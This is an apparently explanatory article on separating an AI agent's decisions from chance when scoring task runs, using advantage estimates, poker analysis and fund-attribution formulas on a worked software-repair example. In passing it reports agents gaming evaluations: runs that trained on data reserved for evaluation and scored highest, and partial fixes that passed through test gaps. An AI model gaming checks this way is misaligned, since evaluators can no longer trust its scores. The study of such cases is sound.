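# Attributing an AI agent's task outcomes to its separate decisions

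## The problem: one result, many decisions

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the output, and decides what to do next. Attributing an agent's outcomes means working out how much each decision contributed to the result of a task, and how much was due to chance. Evaluators need this because the result is usually a single number that comes at the end, after dozens or hundreds of decisions. If an agent repairs a program, for example, the result doesn't show whether it planned well or got lucky halfway through.

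*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent's run as a loop. At each step, the model receives a context containing the instructions and everything that has happened so far. It writes a response, which often includes a request to use a tool. The environment (the files, programs and services the agent works on) returns a result, which is added to the context for the next step. The transcript records these messages, tool calls and tool results in order. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with automated tests that check whether a repair works. They logged 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per run. Zhang's (2026) survey of methods for training such agents, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns per run. These runs routinely total 100,000 to 500,000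 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), with a single reward at the end.

A decision point is a place in a run where the agent could have acted differently. Nearly every step fits this definition, though most steps hardly matter. Opening a file twice makes little difference, while patching the code before finding the cause of the bug can determine whether the run succeeds. The final score applies equally to all of these steps. Zhang gives the example of a failed run with one wrong tool call at turn 3, where a training method that assigns the run's result equally to every step will penalize dozens of correct later actions as much as the wrong call. In a successful run, the same method rewards the wrong call as much as the work that made up for it.

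### How far chance moves a score

Repeating a run under identical settings shows how much the result varies by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, tool-running program and sampling setting through the benchmark ten times each. The gap between a combination's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Each score is an average over 500 tasks, and results on single tasks are far less stable. In one of these set-ups, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts and 15.5 percent in all five. So on about 37 percent of the tasks, five attempts under identical settings include both successes and failures.

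Some of this variation comes from inside the agent. A language model chooses each token partly at random, and its temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely token, but the scores still varied because rounding in parallel computation and the way a server groups requests can change the output. Tools can also add variation. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and since each response depends on everything before it, a small early difference can lead to a different approach to the problem.

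*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports a similar finding from a single task with a graded score, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Six pairings of an agent program with a model were run 52 times each and scored by AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The median pairing's standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the six pairings' averages. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. The exact figures may not generalize from one task, but their direction agrees with the much broader benchmark study.

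Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of chance on a score. But after 52 runs, an evaluator who knows fairly well how good an agent is may still have no idea which of its habits make it so. An average over other runs also does not explain why one particular run caused damage, such as deleting a customer's data.

### Good results from poor decisions

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) starts with the example of a lottery. Two people each pick their favorite numbers, and one of them wins a million dollars. Both picks had the same expected payoff, so the winner's choice of numbers deserves no credit for the prize.

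Good decisions can also lead to a loss. In *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a pair of jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. The first shared cards include two more sixes, and Alice loses a large pot. They still judge that she outplayed Bob, partly because she held back at the end and lost less than a player in her seat normally would.

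Software agents also sometimes succeed by luck. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified tasks and classed 10.7 percent of them as "Lucky Passes". The share ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 percent depending on the model. In the most common kind, which accounted for 42 of the 122 cases, the agent kept making poorly connected attempts until one worked. Its method merges other successful runs on the same task into a map of known routes. It then scores a run on how well it matches the map and whether it moved in a sensible order from exploring to editing to testing.

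That is a judgment about how orderly the work was, and only loosely about luck. In Sahoo and colleagues' breakdown of the 122 runs, 15 took a valid but unusual approach, and another 41 passed with a partial fix because the tests had gaps. The score doesn't estimate how often the same process would have failed on another try, which one would want to know before calling a pass lucky.

A bad decision can also lead to a high score with little chance involved. Of the 312 repeated runs that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared, ten broke the task's rules on data, for instance by training on the file reserved for evaluation. The seven highest-scoring runs were all among those ten.

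People find it hard to ignore the result when they judge a decision, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave participants descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, along with their outcomes. Participants rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of their first experiment, found the same effect with 692 participants, compared with 20 in the original. Someone who grades an agent's transcript knowing that the run passed could make the same mistake.

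### An example: repairing a software fault

In an invented example, an agent has to repair a fault in a program. Success scores 1 and failure scores 0, so the expected score equals the probability of success. The agent can either diagnose the fault first, tracing its cause before changing any code, or guess a patch straight away. It diagnoses first 70 percent of the time, and then succeeds with probability 0.8. When it guesses, it succeeds with probability 0.3. Its overall probability of success is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

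The agent can still succeed after a guess. With probability 0.2, the guess produces an error message that points toward the real cause. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.7, compared with 0.2 without the message, which gives the 0.3 above (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2). After the message, the agent has one more choice that matters, between a careful fix and a hasty one. It chooses the careful fix with probability 0.6. A careful fix works with probability 0.9, and a hasty one with probability 0.4. Anything after the fix counts as chance.

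A second agent is the baseline for comparison. It diagnoses less often and less well, but is better at recovering when a run begins with a guess.

| Probability | Agent | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses first | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Success after diagnosing | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Guesses a patch | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Success after guessing | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Success overall** | **0.65** | **0.48** |
| Informative message after a guess | 0.2 | 0.2 |
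| Success after a guess, with the message | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Success after a guess, without the message | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Careful fix after the message | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Success after a careful fix | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Success after a hasty fix | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the run to explain, the agent guesses a patch, the message appears, the agent makes a careful fix, and the repair succeeds. This sequence has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 3 in 100. Its score is 1, the same as for a success that began with a diagnosis. A failure's score doesn't show how the run began either. About 14 percent of this agent's successes begin with a guess, and 40 percent of its failures begin with a diagnosis.

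### Policy, value and effect

A policy is the rule, usually random in part, by which an agent picks an action in a given situation. At the start of the repair, the agent's policy is to diagnose with probability 0.7 and guess with probability 0.3. The value of a situation is the expected final score from there on, if a stated policy continues the run. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by rewarding good results, write *s* for the situation and *a* for an action:

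- V(s) = the expected final score from *s*, if the policy chooses every action from there on
- Q(s,a) = the expected final score from *s*, if the agent takes action *a* now and the policy chooses every action after that
- decision effect of *a* in *s* = Q(s,a) − V(s)

At the start of the repair, V is 0.65. Q is 0.8 for diagnosing and 0.3 for guessing.

In reinforcement learning, the decision effect is usually called the advantage, and Pan and Schölkopf treat it as the causal effect of an action on the result. It is positive when the action was better than what the policy achieves on average at that point, and negative when it was worse. The decision effects at any one point average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action. So if an agent always guesses at some point, V and Q are equal there, and its guessing has no effect by this measure, even if it is a very bad habit.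 Detecting the habit requires scoring the decisions against a reference policy, meaning another agent or strategy.

The environment also changes the value. Once the agent has guessed, its chances go from 0.3 to 0.7 if the message appears and to 0.2 if it does not, and the agent does not control which happens. The chance effect is the change in value caused by the environment's response. Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment as a second player, "nature", and define the effects of its moves in the same way as the agent's. The starting value plus the effects of both players' moves therefore equals the final result.

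"Luck" in everyday speech covers more than the chance effect does. In the repair run, the agent made a careful fix, but it makes a hasty one 40 percent of the time after the message. The careful fix was lucky in the everyday sense, but the accounting counts it as a decision even though it came from the agent's own random draw.

Both kinds of effect rest on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Zhang defines the effect of a step as the expected difference in result between the action taken and a declared reference action, when the run starts from the same state and continues under the same policy. The effect therefore depends on the choice of reference action and policy. For example, the careful fix succeeds 90 percent of the time, which can be compared with 40 percent for a hasty fix, the 70 percent that the agent averages after the message,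 or the 80 percent that the reference agent averages there. Each comparison measures something different, so an evaluator has to state which one is meant.

All the probabilities are known in the invented case, but for a real agent V and Q are unknown. The transcript contains only the path the run took, and it may leave out part of the situation, such as the state of a server the agent never inspected. Information about the other branches has to come from further runs or from somebody's estimate.

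### Origins of the methods

Other fields faced this problem long before language models could use tools. Investors wanted to know which of a fund manager's decisions explained the gap between the fund's return and a benchmark's. *Performance Attribution* (Bacon, 2019) traces the method to 1972, when the economist Eugene Fama split returns into components and a British working group compared real funds with notional ones that copied only some of the manager's choices. The form that became standard dates from the 1980s. *Determinants of Portfolio Performance* (Brinson, Hood and Beebower, 1986) applied its version to ten years of returns from 91 American pension plans, separating the effect of the weight given to each kind of asset from the effect of the choice of investments within it.

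In poker, it takes many hands to tell a good player from a lucky one. In 2006 Zinkevich and colleagues proved that one can remove the effect of known random events, such as the deal of the cards, without biasing the estimate of how well someone plays. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, introduced a companion method that scores each decision against a baseline strategy. Similar scoring already existed for backgammon and blackjack, where every position has a well-defined best move. Poker positions generally have no such move, and open-ended agent tasks are closer to poker in that respect.

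Credit assignment, as reinforcement learning researchers call it, is the oldest of these lines of work. Pan and Schölkopf cite Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how a machine that has won a game of chess should divide the credit among the decisions that led to the win. Minsky doubted that dividing credit equally among a million decisions would achieve much on complex problems, where decisions build on one another.

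## Choosing which decisions to score and what to compare them with

Before dividing credit, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one decision, what to compare it with, how much the agent should have known at the time, and which number to treat as the result. The same action in the same run can get very different credit depending on these choices.

### What counts as one decision

A language model writes one token at a time, so the token is the smallest unit that can be scored. In an example from *VETTA* (2026), an agent in a simulated household must look at a book under a desk lamp. It walks to a desk, picks up the book and switches on the lamp, taking one turn (a complete response by the model) for each action. Picking up the book receives a credit of 2.35 in the training method's units. Within that response, the word "take" gets 0.18 more than the shared credit and "from" gets 0.70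 less. These token adjustments must average zero over the response, so they don't change its average credit. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) imposes the same rule. Token scores can help in training, but they are hard to read as judgments of the agent's decisions. For example, the agent had little choice about writing "from" because the command's grammar requires it.

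*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several units for assigning credit while training agents to complete tasks in simulated everyday apps. It measured progress after each turn by rerunning the task's acceptance checks. The smallest model completed 71.5 percent of test tasks after training with credit per turn, 65.4 percent with credit per run, 64.7 percent with credit per milestone and 63.2 percent with credit per token. With the largest model, credit per turn and credit per token performed equally well. The token version spread each turn's credit along its tokens, so it had no extra information about which words helped. The experiment supports using the turn as a default, but does not rule out better token-level methods.

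An agent's turn often amounts to one tool call. This is a convenient unit to score because the environment responds to it, but it can still contain several choices. Zhang separates choosing a tool from choosing its input. For example, an agent may sensibly decide to search but then write a useless query.

In a team of agents, the unit can also be a message from one agent to another. Scoring messages helps when a bad instruction caused the failure, but changing a message also changes what the receiving agent does afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a separate survey, lists eight units ranging from the token to the team. Of the 84 entries in its literature pool, 23 use the agent as the unit and two use the message. Only one of those two explicitly estimates what would have happened without the message.

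Larger units are easier to interpret, and there are fewer of them to estimate, but they mix good and bad decisions. In the repair run, the guess, the error message and the careful fix together raise the agent's chance of success from 0.65 to 0.9. Scored as a single unit, they get +0.25, which hides the fact that the guess alone cut the chance to 0.3. A whole strategy, such as always diagnosing first, is an even larger unit that is useful for comparisons over many runs but gives little help in finding where one run went wrong.

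When an agent abandons a plan and starts again, the run should be divided into attempts, each consisting of a plan and its execution. If an agent fails with three plans in succession, correcting an error in the first attempt might have saved the run, and so might correcting a different error in the third, so the run has no single decisive mistake. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split runs at each new plan in *DoVer*. Of the 14 failed runs whose decisive step they considered uncertain, 9 contained several attempts. Earlier attempts still affect later ones, which inherit the edited files and the remaining time.

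The few decisions that matter most are often hard to recognize in advance, as Zhang notes. One way to reduce the amount of scoring is to score large units first and subdivide only the ones with large effects. This can miss a bad decision followed by a lucky event within the same unit, since their effects may cancel out.

### What to compare a decision with

The guess in the repair run lowers the probability of success by 0.35 relative to the agent's own average, because the agent succeeds with probability 0.30 after a guess and 0.65 overall. The same guess lowers it by only 0.08 when measured with the reference agent, which recovers better from a guess (0.40 versus 0.30) and has a lower chance of success to begin with (0.48 versus 0.65).

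Two things differ between these calculations: what the agent might have done instead, and who finishes the run. An evaluator can vary them separately.

| Alternative to the guess | The agent finishes the run | The reference agent finishes the run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's usual mix of openings | 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35 | 0.40 − 0.54 = −0.14 |
| The reference agent's usual mix | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 | 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08 |
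| Diagnosing first | 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |

All six figures are correct, but they measure different things. Someone deciding whether to stop this agent from guessing needs the −0.50 figure, which shows how much the agent loses by guessing instead of diagnosing.

The agent's own average is the easiest reference to use because it requires no second agent, but decision effects measured this way average zero by definition. At the start of the repair, diagnosing is worth +0.15 and guessing −0.35, and 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × (−0.35) = 0. The reference agent, scored against its own average, also gets 0.4 × 0.12 + 0.6 × (−0.08) = 0, even though one agent succeeds 65 percent of the time and the other 48 percent. Some methods for estimating decision effects from data, including the one in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),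 impose this zero average as a constraint.

Such effects can therefore help explain why one of an agent's runs went better than another, but adding them up over any number of runs cannot show that the agent is skilled.

Effects measured against a different policy do carry that information. Scored against the reference agent, the agent's openings are worth 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × (−0.08) = +0.06 on average. Pan and Schölkopf derive the general rule, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002:

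agent's expected score = reference's expected score + expected sum of the agent's decision effects, measured against the reference

The expectation is over runs by the agent being scored. In the repair example, the two agents' scores differ by 0.17, so the agent's decisions after the opening must account for the remaining 0.11. If the reference is an earlier version of the same agent, the sum is the improvement since that version.

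The strongest available reference can be a poor choice for scoring decisions. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in scoring the steps of models' solutions to math problems. A very strong solver can finish correctly even after a useless step, so the step appears to do no harm. A very weak solver also hides the difference between good and bad steps, because it fails after both.

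In the repair example, the contrast can disappear quickly. With one try from each point, the agent's chance of success is 0.5 higher after a diagnosis than after a guess. If a reference makes four independent tries and keeps any success, the difference falls to 0.24. With twenty tries, it is below 0.001. Setlur and colleagues wanted scores for training and found that some references weaker than the trained model were useful, but an evaluator explaining a run faces the same loss of contrast.

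An expert's strategy is another reference. It shows how far the agent falls short of competent practice, though it may be a poor guide in situations the expert never expected. The most demanding reference is the best possible play, because no decision can score above zero against it. Billings and Kan explain that a blackjack program can find the best play by working through every card left in the deck, and a strong backgammon program can estimate it by playing out a position many times. Poker and most open-ended agent tasks have no such standard. For poker, Billings and Kan instead use a simple betting strategy that never bluffs.

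### What the agent could have known

A decision can look reasonable at the time and wrong once more facts come out. In a poker hand that Billings and Kan analyze, Alfred has a pair of kings when the last card gives Betty the best possible hand. Alfred, who can't see Betty's cards, bets. An early scoring tool compared each decision with what the player would have done with every card visible, so it penalized the bet. Their later tool uses a reference player who sees only what Alfred sees. That player also bets, so Alfred gets no penalty.

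The early tool's errors favored cautious players, so they did not average out over many hands. Cautious players reach the last round with doubtful hands less often, so their play was scored against the tool's impossible standard less often.

It is safer to use later facts to estimate how good a position was. Suppose the error message in the repair example appears only for one type of fault, which the agent cannot recognize at the start, and diagnosis works equally well on both types. For a fault that produces the message, the agent's overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.77, so guessing lowers it by only 0.07. For the other type, guessing lowers it by 0.42. Weighted by how common the two types are, these reductions average 0.35, the same as before. Knowing the type changes the score for one run but not the long-run average, as long as the reference policy cannot use that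 knowledge.

Zhang distinguishes decision errors, where the agent knew enough and chose badly, from information gaps and from sensible attempts to find something out. Most current methods for assigning credit do not separate these three. If an agent calls a service without knowing that it failed a second earlier, that is an information gap. But if the agent skipped a quick status check, the evaluator can score that omission as a decision, based on what the agent knew at the time.

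Language models can mistake bad luck for a bad decision when they judge past runs. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) had eleven models write lessons from scripted runs in which an agent used one of two tools. Fresh sessions of the same models then chose a tool for the next run, with both tools' records in view. They chose the less reliable tool 11.6 percent of the time when the lesson came from a chance failure of the more reliable one, compared with 0.4 percent when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

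Telling the lesson writers to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome reduced the 11.6 percent to 7.5 percent. Some of the switching may have been reasonable caution, since a recent failure can be a sign of a continuing fault. The effect was about 18 percentage points where the record left open the possibility of a continuing fault, and 4 points where it included a statement that failures were independent.

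An evaluator can also score decisions without using their outcomes. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected value, as defined by the agent's own beliefs and preferences. The measure is zero for random choice and rises without limit as the agent more reliably picks its best option. This method doesn't require a set of correct answers, but an agent with consistent, false beliefs can score well.

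### What counts as the result

The choice of score affects every value and every decision effect. A pass-or-fail score is simple and often matches what the user wants, but it treats all failures alike. Ma and colleagues' ProCredit paper describes a request to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. One attempt only reads the list of alarms, while another moves the wake-up alarm and switches off one of the others. Both fail, although the second passes two of the three acceptance checks. When all of the smallest model's attempts at a task failed, they still differed in progress in 55 percent of cases.

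Measuring partial progress by counting passed checks gives each check equal weight, even if the user cares about only one. Crediting each step with the checks it newly passes also undervalues investigation. Diagnosing a fault raises the agent's chance of success from 0.65 to 0.8, but it gets no credit because it changes no code and passes no new tests. An evaluator can avoid undervaluing investigation by scoring each step on the progress it leads to by the end of the run.

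Measuring outcomes in money records the size of each gain or loss, which suits an agent that trades or runs a shop. But a few very large results can dominate the average, and it is hard to compare effects across tasks with different amounts at stake.

Errors in any score carry over into the attribution. If a grader passes 10 percent of broken repairs and rejects 5 percent of good ones at random, every measured effect shrinks by 15 percent. Errors that depend on the agent's approach are worse. Suppose gaps in the tests let through a quarter of the broken repairs that began with a guess, and the grader is otherwise accurate. The agent then appears to succeed 47.5 percent of the time after guessing and 70.25 percent of the time overall. Guessing therefore appears to put the success rate about 23 percentage points below the overall rate, when the true difference is 35, and more runs will not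 correct this error.

The environment can also affect the score. A web agent may fail because a page has disappeared or a search engine has returned different results. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that the outcome alone cannot show whether the environment or the model caused the failure, and calls for logging observations and making comparisons under matched conditions.

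Results also vary between repeated attempts at the same task, and a success rate from one run per task hides this variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks rather than from repeated attempts at the same task. The difference between two noisy averages is noisier than either average. If an evaluator estimates the reference agent's 0.40 and 0.48 from 100 separate runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, almost as large as the effect of 0.08. The agent's own effect of 0.35 would be clear with the same number of runs.

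| Question | Suitable unit | Suitable reference |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this run differ from the agent's usual runs? | Turn or tool call | The agent's own average |
| Why does one agent outperform another? | Plan with its execution | The other agent |
| Did an update improve the agent's decisions? | Turn, or plan with its execution | The earlier version |
| How much did poor choices cost? | Turn or tool call | Best possible play if known, otherwise an expert strategy |
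| Did an instruction mislead another agent? | Message | A stated replacement message |
| Which approach should the agent use in future? | Whole strategy | The alternative strategy, carried out by the same agent |

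## Separating planning from execution with fund attribution

The agent in the repair example succeeds 65 percent of the time and the reference agent 48 percent. Some of that gap may come from choosing better openings and some from carrying them out better. Fund analysts have a standard way to separate the two.

### The formulas for funds

An analyst first sorts a fund's holdings into sectors, such as energy or health care. The benchmark holds the same sectors in other proportions. Bacon and Wright (2012), in *Return Attribution*, present the formulas that grew out of the 1986 pension study by Brinson, Hood and Beebower. Each sector *i* has four quantities:

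- wᵢ = the share of the fund's money in the sector
- Wᵢ = the share of the benchmark in the sector
- Rᵢ = the fund's return on its holdings in the sector
- Bᵢ = the benchmark's return in the sector

The fund's total return R is the sum of wᵢRᵢ over all sectors, and the benchmark's total return B is the sum of WᵢBᵢ. Each set of weights adds up to 1. The gap R − B then has three parts, with Σ again meaning the sum over sectors:

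- allocation = Σ (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × Bᵢ
- selection = Σ Wᵢ × (Rᵢ − Bᵢ)
- interaction = Σ (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × (Rᵢ − Bᵢ)

Allocation is what the fund would have gained by changing only the sector weights and earning the benchmark's return in every sector. Selection is what it would have gained by keeping the benchmark's weights and changing only the investments within sectors. Interaction is the remainder, which comes only from sectors where the fund differs from the benchmark in both weight and return.

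In Bacon and Wright's example, a fund returns 10.1 percent and its benchmark 8.2 percent. Allocation accounts for −1.4 points of the difference, selection for +3.2 and interaction for +0.1. The fund did well in energy, where it earned 18 percent against the benchmark's 10, but it chose its sector weights badly.

The formula for allocation gives odd results for single sectors. The fund held 20 percent in financial companies, compared with 30 percent in the benchmark, and the benchmark's financial companies returned 12 percent. The formula charges the fund 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 points for this. But the money went into other sectors, and the benchmark as a whole earned 8.2 percent. The variant named after Brinson and Fachler's 1985 article therefore compares each sector with the whole benchmark:

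allocation in sector *i* = (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × (Bᵢ − B)

The charge for financial companies falls to 0.38 points. Total allocation is still −1.4, because the differences in weight add up to zero.

### The same formulas for agents

To apply the formulas to agents, an evaluator sorts runs by the approach the agent took.

| Fund | Agent |
|---|---|
| Sector | Approach, such as diagnosing first |
| Weight of a sector | Share of runs in which the agent chooses the approach |
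| Return in a sector | Success rate with the approach |
| Allocation | Planning effect |
| Selection | Execution effect |
| Interaction | Interaction effect |

In the repair example, the gap is 0.65 − 0.48 = 0.17, and it divides as follows:

- planning effect = (0.7 − 0.4) × 0.6 + (0.3 − 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.06
- execution effect = 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.4) = 0.02
- interaction effect = (0.7 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.6) + (0.3 − 0.6) × (0.3 − 0.4) = 0.09

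Over half of the gap comes from the interaction between planning and execution. The agent diagnoses more often than the reference agent and is better at it, while it guesses less often and is worse at it.

Brinson and Fachler's correction matters more for agents than for funds because success rates are never negative. The original formula therefore gives a positive score to every approach the agent uses more than the reference does, and a negative score to every approach it uses less. Here it gives +0.18 for diagnosing and −0.12 for guessing, which wrongly implies that guessing less often was a mistake. The corrected figures are +0.036 and +0.024.

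A table of swaps gives the same three effects. Each cell combines one agent's choice of opening with one agent's success rates after it.

| | Agent executes | Reference agent executes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses the opening | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Reference agent chooses the opening | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Changing only the planner raises success from 0.48 to 0.54, and changing only the executor raises it to 0.50. Changing both raises it by 0.17, which is 0.09 more than the sum of the two separate gains. Each part's effect is larger when the evaluator starts with the stronger agent. Swapping in the reference agent's planner then lowers success by 0.15, and swapping in its executor instead lowers it by 0.11.

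### Who gets the interaction effect

Practitioners disagree about how to treat the interaction effect. Brinson, Hood and Beebower labeled it "Other". Bacon and Wright object that no manager sets out to add value through interaction, and they warn against leaving it out of a report or splitting it evenly between the other effects. They count the interaction as part of selection when a manager sets the sector weights first and picks investments afterwards. Morningstar's *Equity Performance Attribution Methodology* (2011) adds it to the manager's second decision, whichever that is. It also includes a version with three separate effects for analysts who do not want to assume an order.

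An agent normally chooses an approach before carrying it out, so under the practitioners' rule, planning accounts for 0.06 and execution for 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11. These figures match the shares of the gap attributed earlier to the agent's openings and its later decisions.

However, an agent may diagnose often because it is good at diagnosing. The interaction then reflects a good choice, and adding it to execution gives planning too little credit. Adding it to planning instead gives 0.15 for planning and 0.02 for execution. An evaluator could test this by making the agent worse at diagnosing, for instance by removing its debugger, and checking whether it guesses more often.

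The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging over both orders. Planning adds 0.06 if the evaluator swaps it in before execution and 0.15 if afterwards, for an average of 0.105. Execution adds 0.11 if swapped in after planning and 0.02 if before, for an average of 0.065. With two parts, this is the even split that Bacon and Wright call misleading. Their objection also applies to agents, since neither swap of the planner changes the success rate by 0.105.

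With more than two parts, the results also depend on how the evaluator removes a part. *Agents that Matter* (2026) studies teams of agents and finds that an agent's measured importance depends on the kind of intervention, the combinations of agents tried and the score used. Removing one agent at a time often produced rankings similar to those from combinatorial methods, which require more computation.

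The four success rates in the table are more informative than any one split between planning and execution, because readers can calculate all the splits from them.

### What counts as the same approach

The line between planning and execution depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the runs. Suppose both agents succeed 90 percent of the time after diagnosing a fault with a debugger and 50 percent of the time after diagnosing it by reading the code. The agent uses the debugger in three quarters of its diagnoses and the reference agent in one quarter. This difference fully explains why their success rates after diagnosing are 0.8 and 0.6.

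| Approaches | Planning | Execution | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing, guessing | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Debugger, reading, guessing | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

The agent now looks like a much better planner and a slightly worse executor, although nothing about the agents has changed. If the evaluator kept sorting runs into narrower approaches, almost every difference between agents would eventually count as planning. The evaluator should therefore use approaches that somebody could act on, such as those a developer could tell the agent to use.

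Sorting runs by the plan an agent announces is risky because agents often don't follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary loop of acting and observing. Only 12 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, carried out the declared steps in order. People also found it hard to judge whether a run had done so. Two annotators who read 100 of the runs reached an agreement of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

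The formulas can also attribute planning effects to execution when agents choose their approach based on the task. Suppose two agents each face an equal number of easy and hard tasks. For both agents, guessing works on 90 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, while diagnosing works on 90 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones. One agent guesses on the easy tasks and diagnoses the hard ones, and succeeds 75 percent of the time. The other does the opposite and succeeds 50 percent of the time. Because both guess in half their runs, the formulas give a planning effect of zero and attribute the entire 25-point difference to execution, even though the agents differ only in which approach they choose for each type of task. Applying the formulas to each task separately and averaging the results fixes this, but requires success rates for both approaches on every task.

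The formulas also need the reference agent's success rate for every approach, and there is no such rate for an approach it never uses. Suppose the evaluated agent rewrites the whole program in 10 percent of its runs and succeeds in 70 percent of those, while the reference agent never rewrites it. Relative to the reference agent's overall success rate of 0.48, these runs add 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.48) = 0.022. This is all a planning effect if the evaluator assumes that the reference agent would also succeed in 70 percent of rewrites, and all interaction if the evaluator assumes 48 percent. A fund analyst has to pick an assumption, but an agent evaluator can instruct the reference agent to rewrite the program and count the successes.

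### Results that build up in stages

Fund returns compound, so effects from separate years do not add up to the overall gap. A fund that earns 10 percent in each of two years ends with 21 percent. If its benchmark earns 5 percent a year, it ends with 10.25 percent. The yearly gaps add up to 10 points, but the fund is 10.75 points ahead. In 1999 David Cariño published a correction that multiplies each effect in period *t* by kₜ / k, where

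kₜ = [ln(1 + Rₜ) − ln(1 + Bₜ)] / (Rₜ − Bₜ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, Rₜ and Bₜ are the total returns for the period, and k is the same expression calculated from the returns over all the periods together. In this example the factor is 1.075 in both years, so the adjusted effects add up to 10.75. Morningstar prefers to compare returns by division, which makes the correction unnecessary.

Agents have a similar problem when a run must get through several stages, because the stages' success rates multiply. Suppose diagnosing requires finding the cause of a fault and then fixing it. The reference agent finds the cause 75 percent of the time and then fixes it 80 percent of the time, so its overall success rate is 0.6. The agent being evaluated finds the cause 80 percent of the time and then always fixes it, so its rate is 0.8. Based on Cariño's method, we can divide the gap of 0.2 in proportion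 to the logarithm of the ratio between the two agents' success rates at each stage. This assigns 0.045 to finding the cause and 0.155 to fixing it.

This works only if each stage's success rate holds for the inputs the stage actually receives. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, chained nine investment tasks, from reading a client's rules to rebalancing the portfolio. They ran the chain 33 times with correct inputs at every stage and 33 times with the model's own outputs passed from one stage to the next.

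Every portfolio obeyed the client's rules when the stages received correct inputs, but none did when they received the model's own outputs from earlier stages. The stages for monitoring, stress-testing and repairing the portfolio still scored perfectly on the inputs they received. The model had misread the rules in the first stage and dropped several limits, so the later stages checked the portfolio only against the limits that remained. The experiment shows that a chain can fail completely even when individual stages score highly. It gives little idea of how common such failures are, because it used one model and one client, and its tools could not express some of the limits.

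### Groups of runs and single runs

The interaction effect is the hardest of the three to measure because it combines all four success rates, each with its own sampling error. With 100 independent runs of the repair agents for each combination of planner and executor, the standard error of the interaction effect is about 0.10, larger than the effect itself (0.09). Reducing the standard error to half the effect takes nearly 500 runs per combination. Using the same tasks for every combination usually reduces this error because differences between tasks partly cancel out.

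The formulas work poorly on a single run. In the repair run, the agent guessed and succeeded, so its weight on guessing and its success rate there are both 1, but it has no success rate for diagnosing. The calculation is still possible if execution includes the interaction. Planning then gets 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08 and execution gets 1 − 0.40 = +0.60. The −0.08 is the decision effect of guessing, measured against the reference agent. The +0.60 covers the lucky error message, the careful fix and the chance that the fix would work, so calling it execution would be wrong. The formulas have no separate term for luck, and luck does not average out in a single run.

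### Experiments that swap planners and executors

Researchers have tested swapping planners and executors in real agents, and Oota and colleagues have also made agents use each approach on every task. None of the experiments below applies the fund formulas to approaches that agents choose freely, or adds Cariño's correction for stages. Both steps are only adaptations of fund attribution so far.

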